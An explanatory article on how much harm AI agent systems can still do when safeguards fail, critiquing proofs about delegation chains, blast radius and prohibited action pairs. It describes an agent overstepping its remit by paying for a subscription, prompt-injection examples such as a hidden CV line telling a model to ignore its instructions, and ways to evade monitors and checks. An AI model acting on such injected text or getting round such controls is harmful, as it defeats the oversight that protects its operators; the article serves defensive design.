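# How much harm remains possible when one safeguard of an AI agent system fails

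## What a damage bound is and what it measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other computer systems as well as write text. Organisations that run agents use safeguards such as filters on incoming text, limits on what the agent may access, spending caps, monitoring, and ways of cutting off its access. A damage bound is an upper limit on the harm that remains possible once one or more of those safeguards has stopped working. It applies to attacks that get through, whereas security teams more often quote the share of attacks that a safeguard stops.

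### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context (the user's request, documents, the results of earlier steps) and proposes an action in a fixed format, naming an operation such as "send email" and the details it needs. Ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the context, and the model then proposes another action. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, identifies two features of this loop that matter for security: nobody fixes the sequence of actions beforehand, and the text that shapes it includes material from strangers. Agents also hand subtasks to other agents, which may hand them on again. The sequence from a person through one or more agents to a tool is called a delegation chain.

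An agent can cause harm without any attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. A human clerk would pass the renewal to someone senior, because it commits the company to a contract. Conventional software would stop, because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps it process invoices, and so pay for it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, in which case the payment passes each separate check.

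Attackers can increase the risk through prompt injection, in which they place text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. SQL injection, the older attack in the title, inserts database commands through a web form. Programmers have a reliable fix for it because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection, and distrusts filters that look for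 known bad phrases because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of trust and permissions in agents, that no one can verify an agent's behaviour in advance. They consider an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and delete the system's files if, and only if, that program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The proof is sound, but it rules out only a perfect checker for all possible agents. It may still be possible to verify a particular, simpler agent. The proof also doesn't apply to a gate that refuses every delete command, because the gate doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. However, such a gate can miss harm that results from a combination of permitted actions. In Muruaga's standard example,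 an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email leaks the documents by doing both.

Designers therefore start by assuming that an attacker will compromise some component, which Muruaga calls "assume breach", and decide beforehand how much harm that can do. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same shift in the research it surveys. Defences at the point where a model's decisions become real actions increasingly aim at containment as well as prevention.

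### The terms

A safety property is a condition that designers intend a system to keep true. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a scheme for government agents that pass work to one another. One such property in the scheme is that no agent grants more authority than it received. If σᵢ is the set of actions permitted at step i of a delegation chain, then σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ. An agent that may read records and check eligibility may give the next agent the right to read without the right to check eligibility, but it cannot add a right to delete.

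Evasion means that an adversary acts as if a safety property were absent, whether by deceiving the check, finding a route around it or switching it off. Treating these methods alike makes calculation easier, but a result about evasion doesn't show how hard the evasion was.

The damage envelope is the set of harmful actions still open to an adversary after evading a stated set of properties. Suppose a system has n properties, Aⱼ is the set of actions that property j permits, and H is the set of harmful actions. When no property has been evaded, the envelope is H ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. Evading property k removes Aₖ from that intersection, which adds to the envelope exactly those harmful actions, if any, that property k alone was blocking. The envelope may be non-empty even before any evasion, as the agent that reads and emails shows. To capture that case, the members of the sets have to be sequences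 of actions. The number of actions in an envelope does not measure how much harm is possible, because a single action, such as transferring the balance, can do a lot of damage.

Blast radius is the set of systems, data and people that the failure of one component can harm, directly or through whatever depends on it. Muruaga turns this into a formula for a single agent in a chain. Each resource r has a weight, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling, β_max, on the total weight it may use up. The agent's maximal blast radius is every resource it has permission to use whose weight is no more than what remains of its ceiling, β_max − β_consumed. An agent with a ceiling of 0.5 that has used 0.3 can still reach any permitted resource weighted 0.2 or less. People set the weights when they deploy the system, so if they mistakenly give a permitted customer database a weight of 0.1,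 this agent can still reach it.

Graceful degradation means that losing one safeguard weakens some guarantees by a known, limited amount and leaves others in force. Patil proves a theorem of this type for a model with seven properties. Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm requires more than one to fail, which helps less if a single cause can defeat them together. A system can have defence in depth and still degrade badly. For example, if two injection filters protect an agent with unlimited permissions, the second may well catch an attack that gets past the first, but an attack that gets past both can use all of the agent's permissions.

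A damage bound depends on a trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Muruaga's trusted base includes the service that establishes identities, the software that decides and enforces policy, the signed policy files, the approval service and the audit store. Patil relies on one central authority service and acknowledges this dependence, comparing it to the way a programming language's safety guarantees depend on a correct compiler.

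### Making harm less likely and making it smaller

Some safeguards, such as injection detectors and training a model to prefer its instructions over anything in the data, lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Others, such as narrow permissions and spending caps, leave that chance unchanged but limit the damage. Suppose an agent can pay out $50,000 and one malicious email in a hundred fools it. A better filter that cuts this rate to one in a thousand reduces the expected loss per email tenfold, but the worst case is still $50,000. A $500 cap leaves the rate at one in a hundred but cuts the largest possible payment a hundredfold. If the cap applies to each payment and not to the running total, a hundred payments can still add up to $50,000.

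Only safeguards that limit the result can supply a damage bound, and whether a safeguard does this depends on where its check runs. Muruaga argues that injected text can override a rule such as "Always ask before deleting" in the model's instructions, because the rule is only more text. The same rule does limit the outcome when separate software enforces it by holding the deletion until a person approves. However, Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe approval fatigue, in which users who face too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. Behind the approval gate they recommend nested containment: a sandbox around the process, then limits on files, network access, call rate and budget. An agent contained too tightly cannot do its job, and they treat finding the tightest workable containment as the central difficulty.

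OpenAI similarly distinguishes an attempted action from a completed impact. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug may find instructions in the code repository to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may try to follow them. If repository rules block the change and the agent can propose code but not merge it, the company loses some time and perhaps has to reject a bad proposal.

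### Three measures for a deployed agent

OpenAI offers three measures for assessing a particular deployment. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

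The guide applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the agent can open 40,000 case files. Its reachable surface is then all 40,000 files plus the ability to prepare messages to people outside the company. If the company requires a person to approve each message, the agent can no longer complete a disclosure by email on its own. But approval does not undo the reading, and OpenAI notes that the data may still leave by another permitted path. If the agent may also search the web, it can send a customer's account number out of the company in a query before any reviewer sees a draft, so its maximum completed effect still includes disclosure.

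The guide's remedy is to limit both the agent's data access and its outbound effects. If the agent can open only the current case file and has no outbound channel except the reviewed reply, a careless approval exposes only one customer's data.

Effective blast radius, however, assumes that the controls are enforced, while a damage bound concerns the harm that remains possible when one of them is not. If the approval step in the invented company fails, the loss is up to 40,000 files with unlimited reading, but only one file per case the agent handles if reading is limited to the current case. This difference between the two designs may not be visible while the reviewer is alert. OpenAI presents the measures as a quick way to assess risk and gives no units or formula for them, so two teams could score the same agent differently. The score also depends on what counts as "independent", and it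 is doubtful that a second model counts if it reads the same poisoned text before approving.

### Least privilege and blast radius before agents

The underlying idea dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. They wrote that its main purpose was to limit the damage from accident or error. They also assumed that nobody knew how to build a flawless system, and offered their principles as ways to make flaws fewer and less serious. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because their job is defined only as the work proceeds. Shi and colleagues observe that the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

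The "blast radius" of an explosion is the distance within which it does harm. Cloud engineers borrowed the term for how far the effects of a fault reach, and Kang (2025), in slides for Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines it as the maximum impact that might follow when a system fails. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes limiting that impact by dividing a service into cells, which are complete copies that share no data and each serve some of the customers. With ten cells, the failure of one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

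In AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, Colm MacCárthaigh works through a smaller case, a service with eight servers and one customer whose requests crash any server that handles them. If every server can take every request, the bad requests move from one server to the next until all eight are down and 100% of customers lose service. If the servers are divided into four fixed pairs, each serving a quarter of the customers, only 25% lose service. If the pairs can overlap, eight servers make 28 different pairs (8 × 7 / 2). With customers spread evenly over those pairs, only 1 in 28, under 4%, shares both servers with the customer sending the bad requests.

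The figure of 1 in 28 depends on a second safeguard, retries. Of the other 27 pairs, 12 include one of the two crashed servers, and customers on those pairs keep their service only because their software tries again on the healthy server. Without retries, customers on 13 of the 28 pairs, about 46%, would see failures, more than the 25% from plain division. Failures can also spread between cells through anything the cells share. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that calls between cells create dependencies, and that a complicated service for assigning requests to cells merely moves the problem to that service.

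The analogy holds only partly for agents. Cells limit how many customers a fault reaches, but not how badly it harms each one. A customer can retry after losing service for a minute, but retrying doesn't undo the leak of a medical record. Also, an attacker who holds one agent's credentials will look for a credential that works in every cell.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof gives an upper limit on harm for every case in its model of a system, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it does not limit harm in cases outside the model. Muruaga assumes, for example, that the adversary cannot operate across sessions, so the limit does not apply when an attacker plants text in an agent's long-term memory in one session for use in a later one. Probability models give a figure for a whole stack of safeguards, but somebody has to supply the failure rate of each layer and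 decide how strongly the layers' failures are correlated.

Experiments test working software on a chosen sample of attacks. Muruaga inserts the attacker's action directly into the agent's sequence of steps, so the test measures the safeguards behind the model whether or not the attack would have worked on the model itself. Patil's system caught all 150 attacks in its benchmark, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 97.5% to 100% for the catch rate, but that interval assumes further attacks of the same kind. The system's intent check, working alone, caught 13% of skilfully paraphrased requests.

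The loss in an incident is a lower limit on the harm that was possible, because it comes from one attack on one system by an attacker who had a particular goal and may have stopped after reaching it. The loss from a successful laboratory attack is also a lower limit. A loss larger than a claimed bound refutes the bound if the system met its assumptions, but a long period without incidents cannot establish a bound.

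## What proofs say when one property is removed

SentinelAgent is Patil's scheme for government agents that pass work to one another. According to one theorem about Patil's model, an adversary who evades only one of the seven safety properties can take at most one of eleven actions. According to another, some limit remains in each of the 126 ways of evading between one and six of the properties. These results restrict harm much less than they appear to, mostly for reasons that would apply to other proofs of this type.

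### The seven properties

In SentinelAgent, an agent can delegate part of its task only through a central program called the Delegation Authority Service. If the service approves a request, it issues a token, a signed record that the receiving agent needs to act. The token lists the two agents, the actions the receiving agent may take, the purpose of the task, the government security controls that apply and an expiry time. It also holds a hash of the previous token, a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone alters that token. Agents cannot sign tokens. The service enforces seven properties.

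| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1, authority narrowing | No agent passes on more authority than it received |
| P2, intent preservation | Each subtask fits what the person originally asked for |
| P3, policy preservation | Security controls attached at the start stay attached at every later step |
| P4, traceability | For any action, the service can rebuild the chain of tokens back to the person who authorised it |
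| P5, containment | Once the service detects a violation, the number of further unauthorised actions has a limit |
| P6, permitted calls | The agent makes only the software calls on a list that goes with its authority |
| P7, permitted outputs | The agent returns only the types of output on a similar list |

Patil's example is a citizen's claim for disability benefits. An intake agent gives a records agent the right to read records. The records agent tries to send data to an outside address, and the service blocks the call because it is not on the agent's list (P6). The agent then runs a permitted query but tries to return the result as a demographic profile. The service blocks that too, because the agent may return only record data, summaries and counts (P7).

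Six of the properties need only exact comparisons of lists, signatures and hashes. For P2, the service must judge whether a subtask described in ordinary language fits the original request. A keyword filter rejects subtasks containing words such as "exfiltrate", and a small language model checks whether the subtask contradicts the request. A final rule overrides the model's finding of a contradiction if the subtask contains ordinary office words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no forbidden ones. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker who knows the rule can use it to override the model by adding "verify".

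Patil argues that no exact rule could do this job, because the same sentence can describe an innocent task or a harmful one. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" might mean supporting the community or selling data to insurers. The argument seems right for any check that sees only the sentence.

The paper's bound on how often P2 fails is less convincing. It puts the chance that a malicious request gets through at no more than (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the precision of the language model and of the keyword filter. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are malicious. A filter that flags one malicious request in a thousand, and nothing else, has perfect precision but misses the other 999. The formula would still give a failure rate of zero. It is safer to assume that a capable adversary can evade P2 and to ask what the other six properties still prevent.

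### What the model checker covered

Patil describes those six as "enforced by construction", meaning that the service refuses to sign a token or pass on a call that would break them. To argue this, Patil assumes that nobody compromises the service, the weights of its language models are intact, network connections are encrypted and at least one agent in each chain is honest.

Patil also wrote the design in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system may move from one state to the next, and used a program called TLC to check the properties in every reachable state. The larger of two configurations had 2,744,789 states, and TLC found no violation of the six properties. The check excluded P2 because it is probabilistic.

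This is good evidence that the design has no logical gap, such as an order of delegations and revocations that would let authority grow. But the check covers the design only with its rules in force, so it cannot show what an adversary could do after evading one of them. It also doesn't cover the prototype, whose roughly 350 lines of Python could contain a mistake that isn't in the specification. The theorems about evasion come from a separate calculation that enumerates combinations of properties.

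### The general form

The formula for the damage envelope after a single evasion extends to any set E of evaded properties. With H and Aᵢ as before (the harmful actions, and the actions that property i permits), it becomes:

D(E) = H ∩ ⋂ Aᵢ, taken over every i not in E.

The envelope never shrinks as E grows, because each further evasion removes one set from the intersection. In symbols, if E ⊆ F then D(E) ⊆ D(F).

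An easier way to calculate this by hand is to list each harmful action's blockers, meaning the properties that forbid it. The action is in D(E) exactly when E includes all of its blockers. The table below does this for four harmful actions by the records agent, using only three of the properties to keep it small.

| Harmful action | P4, traceability | P6, permitted calls | P7, permitted outputs |
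|---|---|---|---|
| a. Send records to an outside address | allows | blocks | allows |
| b. Turn a permitted query into a demographic profile | allows | allows | blocks |
| c. Fetch data through an unlisted call and return it as a demographic profile | allows | blocks | blocks |
| d. Put biased reasoning into a permitted eligibility result | allows | allows | allows |

Before any evasion, the envelope is {d}. Evading P6 makes it {a, d}, and evading P7 makes it {b, d}. Evading both makes it {a, b, c, d}, although neither evasion alone adds c.

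### The theorems tested against it

Patil's minimality theorem states that none of the seven properties is redundant. For each one, Patil constructs an attack that succeeds when that property is missing and fails when all seven hold. For instance, scope escalation succeeds without P1, and an unauthorised call within the agent's scope succeeds without P6. This is a reason to keep all seven properties, but it also means that only one property blocks each attack, so there is no defence in depth against any of them. Evading that one property is enough for the attack to succeed, whereas an action with three blockers stays blocked after any two are evaded.

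Under the graceful degradation theorem, evading one property leaves an envelope strictly smaller than the full set of actions. This is a weak requirement, which an envelope of ten out of eleven actions would meet. Patil calculates a much smaller envelope, at most 1/11 of the full set after any single evasion, or a 90.9% reduction. This fits the minimality theorem if the seven attacks are among the eleven actions, because evading a property then allows the one attack that only that property blocked.

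If so, the model contains no harmful action that gets past all seven properties. Such an action would remain open whichever property was evaded, so every evasion would leave at least two attacks open, that action and the new one. But Patil describes such an action among the limitations of P7. The output check tests a result's type, not its content, so biased reasoning inside a permitted "eligibility result" passes (action d in the table). Patil also concedes that an attack combining a permitted call, a permitted output type and innocent wording would succeed. Evading P2 adds one action to the envelope in the model, but in a benefits office that action could be wrongly denying every claim the agent handles.

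The eleven is also a modelling choice. Adding nine more actions that several properties block would turn 1/11 into 1/20 without making anyone safer.

The defence-in-depth completeness theorem concerns combinations. Seven properties have 2⁷ − 2 = 126 subsets other than the empty set and the full set, and Patil enumerates them all. For each, the paper computes the envelope as "the intersection of individual evasion capabilities". If those capabilities are the envelopes from single evasions, the method gives the wrong answer whenever the adversary evades two or more properties. For two different properties j and k,

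D({j}) ∩ D({k}) = H ∩ ⋂ Aᵢ over all i = D(∅).

This happens because D({j}) still includes the restriction Aₖ, and D({k}) still includes Aⱼ, so intersecting the two envelopes restores both restrictions. In the table, {a, d} ∩ {b, d} = {d}, which is the envelope before any evasion. The union, {a, b, d}, is closer but still leaves out c.

Of the 126 combinations, 119 involve two or more evasions. If nothing harmful gets past all seven properties, as in the reading above, intersecting the single-evasion envelopes gives the empty set for all 119. That would mean an adversary who evaded six properties could do less than one who evaded only one. Evading six properties allows at least the six attacks that those properties were each blocking alone, so the correct envelope is at least 6/11.

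The sentence in the paper may just describe the calculation badly, since intersecting the sets that the surviving properties permit would be correct. The theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on that sentence. Patil concludes that the adversary is bounded because at least one property remains in all 126 cases, and at least one must remain because each case removes at most six of the seven properties.

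A remaining property limits harm only if it forbids something harmful. If only P4 remains, the adversary cannot tamper with the chain of tokens but can still take all four actions in the table, deleting or sending whatever the software can reach. Investigators can then trace each action to the person who authorised the task, but after a prompt injection that person is one of the victims.

P5 alone may be no better. Its limit starts when the service detects a violation, and an adversary who has evaded the checks on intent, calls and outputs has evaded most of what would detect one. P3 keeps the names of security controls attached to a token, so its value depends on whether other software applies those controls. The theorem counts all these cases as "bounded".

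### When evading one property weakens another

The formula treats each Aᵢ as fixed, but in SentinelAgent the lists behind P6 and P7 depend on the agent's authority, which P1 is supposed to limit. If an attacker gets past P1 with a right to delete records, the result depends on how the service makes the new agent's list of permitted calls. The paper describes two ways to make this list.

One way to list the calls P6 allows is to look up the agent's authority in a registry and include every call that goes with it. The deletion call then appears on the list and P6 lets it through, so a single evasion defeats two properties. The other way is to start from the previous agent's list and remove any calls beyond the new agent's authority. Deletion was never on the earlier list, so P6 still blocks it. Patil's account of graceful degradation relies on P6 continuing to restrict calls after P1 fails,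 which requires the second method. But with that method, the scope escalation in the minimality theorem gives the attacker a token with wider authority but no new calls to use it on.

P1 has a similar weakness because it compares each token only with the one before it. Say a person authorises an agent to read records and check eligibility, and that agent passes on only the right to read. At the next step, an attacker evades P1 and adds the right to delete. If the agent that holds this right then passes it to another, P1 allows the transfer, because the right is no wider than what the agent already holds.

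In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) avoids this by calculating an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions at every step of its chain, leaving out any that have expired. The right to delete is missing from the earlier steps, so adding it later has no effect. A compromised agent is still limited to what everyone before it in the chain was allowed to do, as long as nobody can rewrite the record of those steps. Tallam argues for this from the structure of the system and doesn't offer a formal proof.

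### How much a revoked agent can still do

P5 is the one property in SentinelAgent that directly counts unauthorised actions. When the service detects a violation, it revokes the token responsible and every token descended from it. The limit on what happens afterwards depends on the risk of the tool:

- For high-risk tools, such as those that delete records, change personal data or send data outside, the service must authorise every call. After revocation it refuses, so the limit is zero.
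- For medium-risk tools, such as those that read personal data, the agent checks for revocation at a fixed interval h. It can go on acting until the next check, so the limit is its throughput multiplied by h.
- For low-risk tools, such as those that read public data, there is only a later audit, and the number of actions has no limit.

(The paper's formula for the medium tier literally multiplies h by h, which would give squared seconds. The explanation below it uses throughput.)

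An agent that reads 20 people's records a second and checks for revocation every 30 seconds can read 600 more records after the service revokes it. Shortening the interval to one second cuts this to 20 records but requires many more messages to the service. In Patil's measurements, revoking a chain of two tokens takes only 0.009 milliseconds, so nearly all of the loss comes from the interval between checks.

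The bound leaves out what the agent did before detection. If detection takes ten minutes, the same agent has already read 12,000 records, and the 600 add only 5% to that. The zero for high-risk tools also applies only after revocation. Until then, the service may authorise harmful calls because they look legitimate. If ten descendant agents are running when the revocation comes, each can continue until its next check, so the limit is ten times as large.

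Patil has the agents do the periodic check, so an attacker who controls an agent can make it skip the check. The limit therefore holds only if the service refuses any call from an agent whose authorisation is out of date. For outages, Patil suggests that agents that cannot reach the service could work from cached authorisation for a limited time, with every action marked for later audit. If this includes high-risk tools, the limit for those tools is no longer zero, and an attacker who can cut the connection can cause the outage. Tallam's design instead fails closed, so an action goes ahead only if every part of the system that has to enforce the decision confirms it.

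### One service behind all seven

According to the completeness theorem, an adversary gets unrestricted access only by evading all seven properties at once, which requires compromising the Delegation Authority Service. Because this service enforces every property, an adversary who compromises it does not need to defeat each one separately.

Parts of the service are similar on a smaller scale. Its eight components include the token signer, the call checker and the output checker. An attacker who steals the signing key can forge a token with any authority, any list of permitted calls and no security controls. The token would pass P1, P3, P6 and P7, unless the service also compared it with its own records. Patil's enumeration includes these four properties as one of 35 four-property combinations, but doesn't mark this combination as easier to reach than the other 34. A better analysis would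 list the properties that fail with each component and calculate D(E) for that set.

To protect the service, Patil proposes keeping keys in dedicated hardware, replacing them regularly, logging the service's own operations, and running three copies of the service with two signatures required on each token. The paper tests the three-copy design in a simulation of nine fault scenarios. When one copy crashed, lost its network connection or produced corrupt signatures, all 50 test tokens were still valid. When two copies crashed, or one crashed and another produced corrupt signatures, the system accepted none of the 20 test tokens. Requiring two signatures added less than 0.03 milliseconds per token.

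The arrangement handles one faulty copy and fails closed when too few honest copies remain. It protects less against a fault that all the copies share. If the three copies run the same code and that code compares scopes wrongly, all three will sign the same bad token. The corrupt copy in the simulation produced bad signatures, which are easy to reject, but an attacker who controls two copies can produce valid signatures on a false token. The extra signatures also protect only the issuing of tokens, so they don't help if an attacker disables the component that checks calls. In their work on systems that must keep working after failures, Cowan, Delcambre and colleagues treat security breaches as a type of failure that replication cannot mask.

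Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out more generally that a fault-tolerant system is correct only under a failure model, which typically limits how many parts can fail at once. Failures in real systems sometimes exceed that limit, so the researchers propose specifying what a system should still do when this happens. SentinelAgent has such a specification for two crashed copies, which is to issue nothing, but it has none for two compromised copies.

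Another response is to divide the powers of the service. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a design in which one layer proposes an action, another decides on it, another issues the permission and a separate enforcement point verifies it. If the deciding layer receives genuine information from intact components, no other layer can widen the permitted actions by itself. Goujon labels this a reasoned claim and not a proved one, and the deciding layer is still a single point of failure. The book's one authorisation guarantee assumes a correct enforcement point on every path by which an agent can act, intact keys, and an executed action identical to the verified one. SentinelAgent's P6 needs the same conditions. If an agent can reach a database without going through the service, P6 doesn't restrict what it does there.

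### Writing down what remains

The problem of specifying how a weakened system behaves predates AI agents. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) introduced the relaxation lattice, a family of specifications ordered by how much they permit. Each specification corresponds to a set of constraints that the program can still satisfy. If the program satisfies them all, it meets its "preferred" specification. If it has to give up some constraints, a weaker specification applies, which allows extra behaviour that the designers don't want but will tolerate.

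In one of their examples, other users have locked some of the items in a queue. The preferred rule might be to take the oldest item, and the relaxed rule is to take the oldest unlocked item. Items may then come out of order, but a process still cannot take just any item. They also apply the method to crashed sites, to reading a value too soon after someone writes it, and to security breaches in which a program acquires capabilities it shouldn't have.

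SentinelAgent's seven properties would give a lattice of 128 points: all seven holding, none holding, and the 126 combinations in between. The envelope formula orders them the same way, since fewer constraints permit more behaviour. Patil shows that each of the 126 points has at least one surviving property, whereas Herlihy and Wing's method requires the author to describe what the system may do at each point. The entry for P4 alone would be something like "agents may make any call and return any output, and investigators can trace what they did", which does not limit damage.

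Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, object that the lattice grows exponentially with the number of constraints and that designers have to specify a response for every point. Seven properties are manageable, but twenty would give more than a million combinations. They instead group components by function and examine closely only the groups the system cannot work without. The accompanying paper, *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, applies this method to a lift controller. The controller for a seven-floor building has 91 components, which gives 2⁹¹ combinations of working and failed components. But 64 of them are optional and 12 must always work, which leaves 15 to examine, or 32,768 combinations.

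The list of blockers is an even shorter way to find damage envelopes. A table of eleven actions and seven properties has 77 entries, and anyone can read all 128 envelopes from it. The table stays small only if each row is a single action. If harm comes from sequences of actions, such as reading a file and then emailing it, the number of rows grows quickly with the length of the sequence.

Shelton and Koopman's model also assumes that a failed component stops producing output. They explicitly exclude components that keep running and give wrong answers that look valid, which may happen under attack. The envelope formula covers a check that wrongly approves an action, since that has the same effect as having no check. It doesn't cover a component that gives false information to other checks, as when wider authority under P1 lengthens the list for P6.

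The formula also doesn't cover a property that fails only partly. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses this case for GR(1), a restricted logical notation for what a system must always or eventually do. The baseline method adapts a specification by removing requirements. The paper instead searches for weaker versions to keep, for example by changing a condition that must always hold into one that must eventually hold. It doesn't claim that the search finds the best possible weakening.

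SentinelAgent already has a requirement weakened in this way. A revoked agent must never use a high-risk tool, but it may use a medium-risk one until its next check. A calculation that treats each property as either present or absent would have to count the medium-risk rule as a complete failure. A relaxation lattice could give that rule its own point, with the loss after detection stated as throughput multiplied by h.

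## Proved limits on delegated authority and cumulative loss

Patil's theorems concern which actions an adversary can still take. They do not limit the harm that permitted actions can do when they are combined, repeated, or taken by several agents at once. Muruaga proves one theorem about authority along a delegation chain and another about combinations of actions. Neither theorem limits the total when an agent delegates to several others in parallel. Limiting that total requires some form of shared or divided budget.

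### How authority narrows along a chain

In Muruaga's scheme, software outside the model gives each agent a scope with four parts, S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential. X lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. When an agent delegates, the software combines its scope with the scope defined for the receiving agent's role:

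S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

An agent that receives delegated work gets only the permissions that appear in both its own scope and the delegating agent's, and it must obey the prohibitions in either. Suppose a coordinating agent may read and send material from the case files and the calendar. It delegates work to a records agent whose role allows reading and deleting in the case files and the archive. The records agent can read the case files for that work, but it cannot delete anything or open the archive, because the coordinator has no permission to do either.

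Each session also has a budget with six ceilings, which limit delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the combining of actions across domains, and computing cost. Agents cannot change the ceilings, which can only fall along the delegation chain.

Muruaga's default formula for a resource's weight gives 40% to how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% to how hard the damage is to reverse and 20% to the sensitivity of the data. In the paper's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. The suggested default cuts the ceiling by 30% each time one agent delegates to another. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and no agent has spent anything, it can reach the database. The second and third agents, with ceilings of 0.7 and 0.49, can reach the team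 document but not the customer record. The fourth, at 0.343, can reach only the calendar entry.

The first theorem, blast-radius monotonicity, is that an agent's maximal blast radius never exceeds that of the agent it received its authority from. Since that radius consists of the permitted resources that fit within the unspent part of the agent's ceiling, the proof compares the two agents' permissions and unspent ceilings:

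1. Combining scopes can only remove resources, so the receiver's R is a subset of the delegator's.
2. The receiver's ceiling is no higher, and it starts with the delegator's consumption already counted against it. Its unspent part is therefore no larger.
3. Any resource light enough for the smaller remainder is light enough for the larger one.

The receiver's blast radius is therefore a subset of the delegator's, and the same argument applies to every later delegation. The second step must hold whenever an agent acts, not only at delegation. If the delegator consumes another 0.2 after handing over the task, the software must also add 0.2 to the receiver's consumption.

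An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can therefore reach only what the agent above it could reach, which may still be a great deal. Muruaga acknowledges that if the roles are equally broad and the ceiling stays the same, the blast radius is as large at the eighth hop as at the first. The 30% cut lowers the ceiling, but it is a setting and not part of the theorem.

### Prohibited combinations

The list X can stop an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email from doing both in one session. Suppose X contains the pair (read confidential, send external). When the agent reads a confidential file, the gateway that carries out its actions records the action's type in the session history. If the agent then proposes an external email, the gateway finds the other half of the pair in the history and refuses. The order does not matter, so an agent that has already emailed a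 customer cannot read a confidential file later in the same session.

An attacker can get around a forbidden pair of action types by adding a step, for example by reading a file, writing its contents to a shared folder and then sending the copy internally. Muruaga therefore also supports bans on ordered lists of three or more action types. The gateway refuses any action that would complete such a list, even if other actions came in between.

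The soundness theorem assumes that every prohibited outcome, such as a leak of confidential data, requires at least one particular pair of action types. If X, the list of forbidden pairs, contains such a pair for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of actions that the gateway admits can produce any of those outcomes. This holds because a leak would require both types of action in a listed pair, and the gateway refuses the second once the first is in the history.

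The theorem comes close to restating what the gateway does, so its value depends on its three conditions. The first is that the list is complete. Muruaga's coverage score counts only outcomes somebody has written down, so a list can score 100% and still miss a harm nobody thought of. Completeness also depends on how the software classifies tools. If it labels an export tool "write" when the tool sends data outside, the pair for reading and sending doesn't apply. In one of Muruaga's tests, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

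The second condition is that the gateway admits actions one at a time. Otherwise, if one sub-agent asks to read a file while another asks to send an email, the gateway might check both requests against a history that contains neither and approve both.

The third is that the list stays fixed for the session. Some tasks need a prohibited pair, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client, and the person starting the session can lift the ban on that pair beforehand. The theorem then applies to the list without that pair. But the ban is lifted for the whole session, so another check, such as the task's own list of permitted files, has to stop an injected instruction from sending a different confidential file to a stranger. Nobody can lift the longer ordered lists this way.

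The theorem does not cover harm from a single permitted action. For example, an agent allowed to make payments can pay the wrong person without completing any pair.

### Three sub-agents with one remainder

Muruaga defines a chain as a single line of agents, each receiving its authority from the one before. Real agents often delegate to several others at once. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 1.0 has spent 0.4 and delegates to three sub-agents with the same ceiling. Each inherits the 0.4 already spent and has 0.6 left. Monotonicity holds in each of the three resulting chains, because 0.6 is no more than the delegator had left. But together the three sub-agents can spend 1.8, which would bring the total to 2.2 against a ceiling of 1.0.

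The paper's formal accounting does not prevent sub-agents from together spending more than their delegator had left. It requires each agent to inherit at least its delegator's consumption, but it has no rule that adds a sub-agent's spending to the delegator's total or to those of the other sub-agents. The default 30% cut to each sub-agent's ceiling doesn't prevent the overspending either. If a delegator with a ceiling of 1 has spent 0.4, it has 0.6 left. Each sub-agent would have a ceiling of 0.7 and 0.3 left, so three of them could spend 0.9. None of the six ceilings directly limits the number of branches, and the depth ceiling limits only the length of each branch.

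Muruaga describes the budget as part of the whole session's state, which the gateway holds and updates before each action. An implementation with one counter per session would stop the three sub-agents at a combined total of 0.6. But the theorem would also hold for an implementation with one counter per agent, so it cannot establish a limit on the total.

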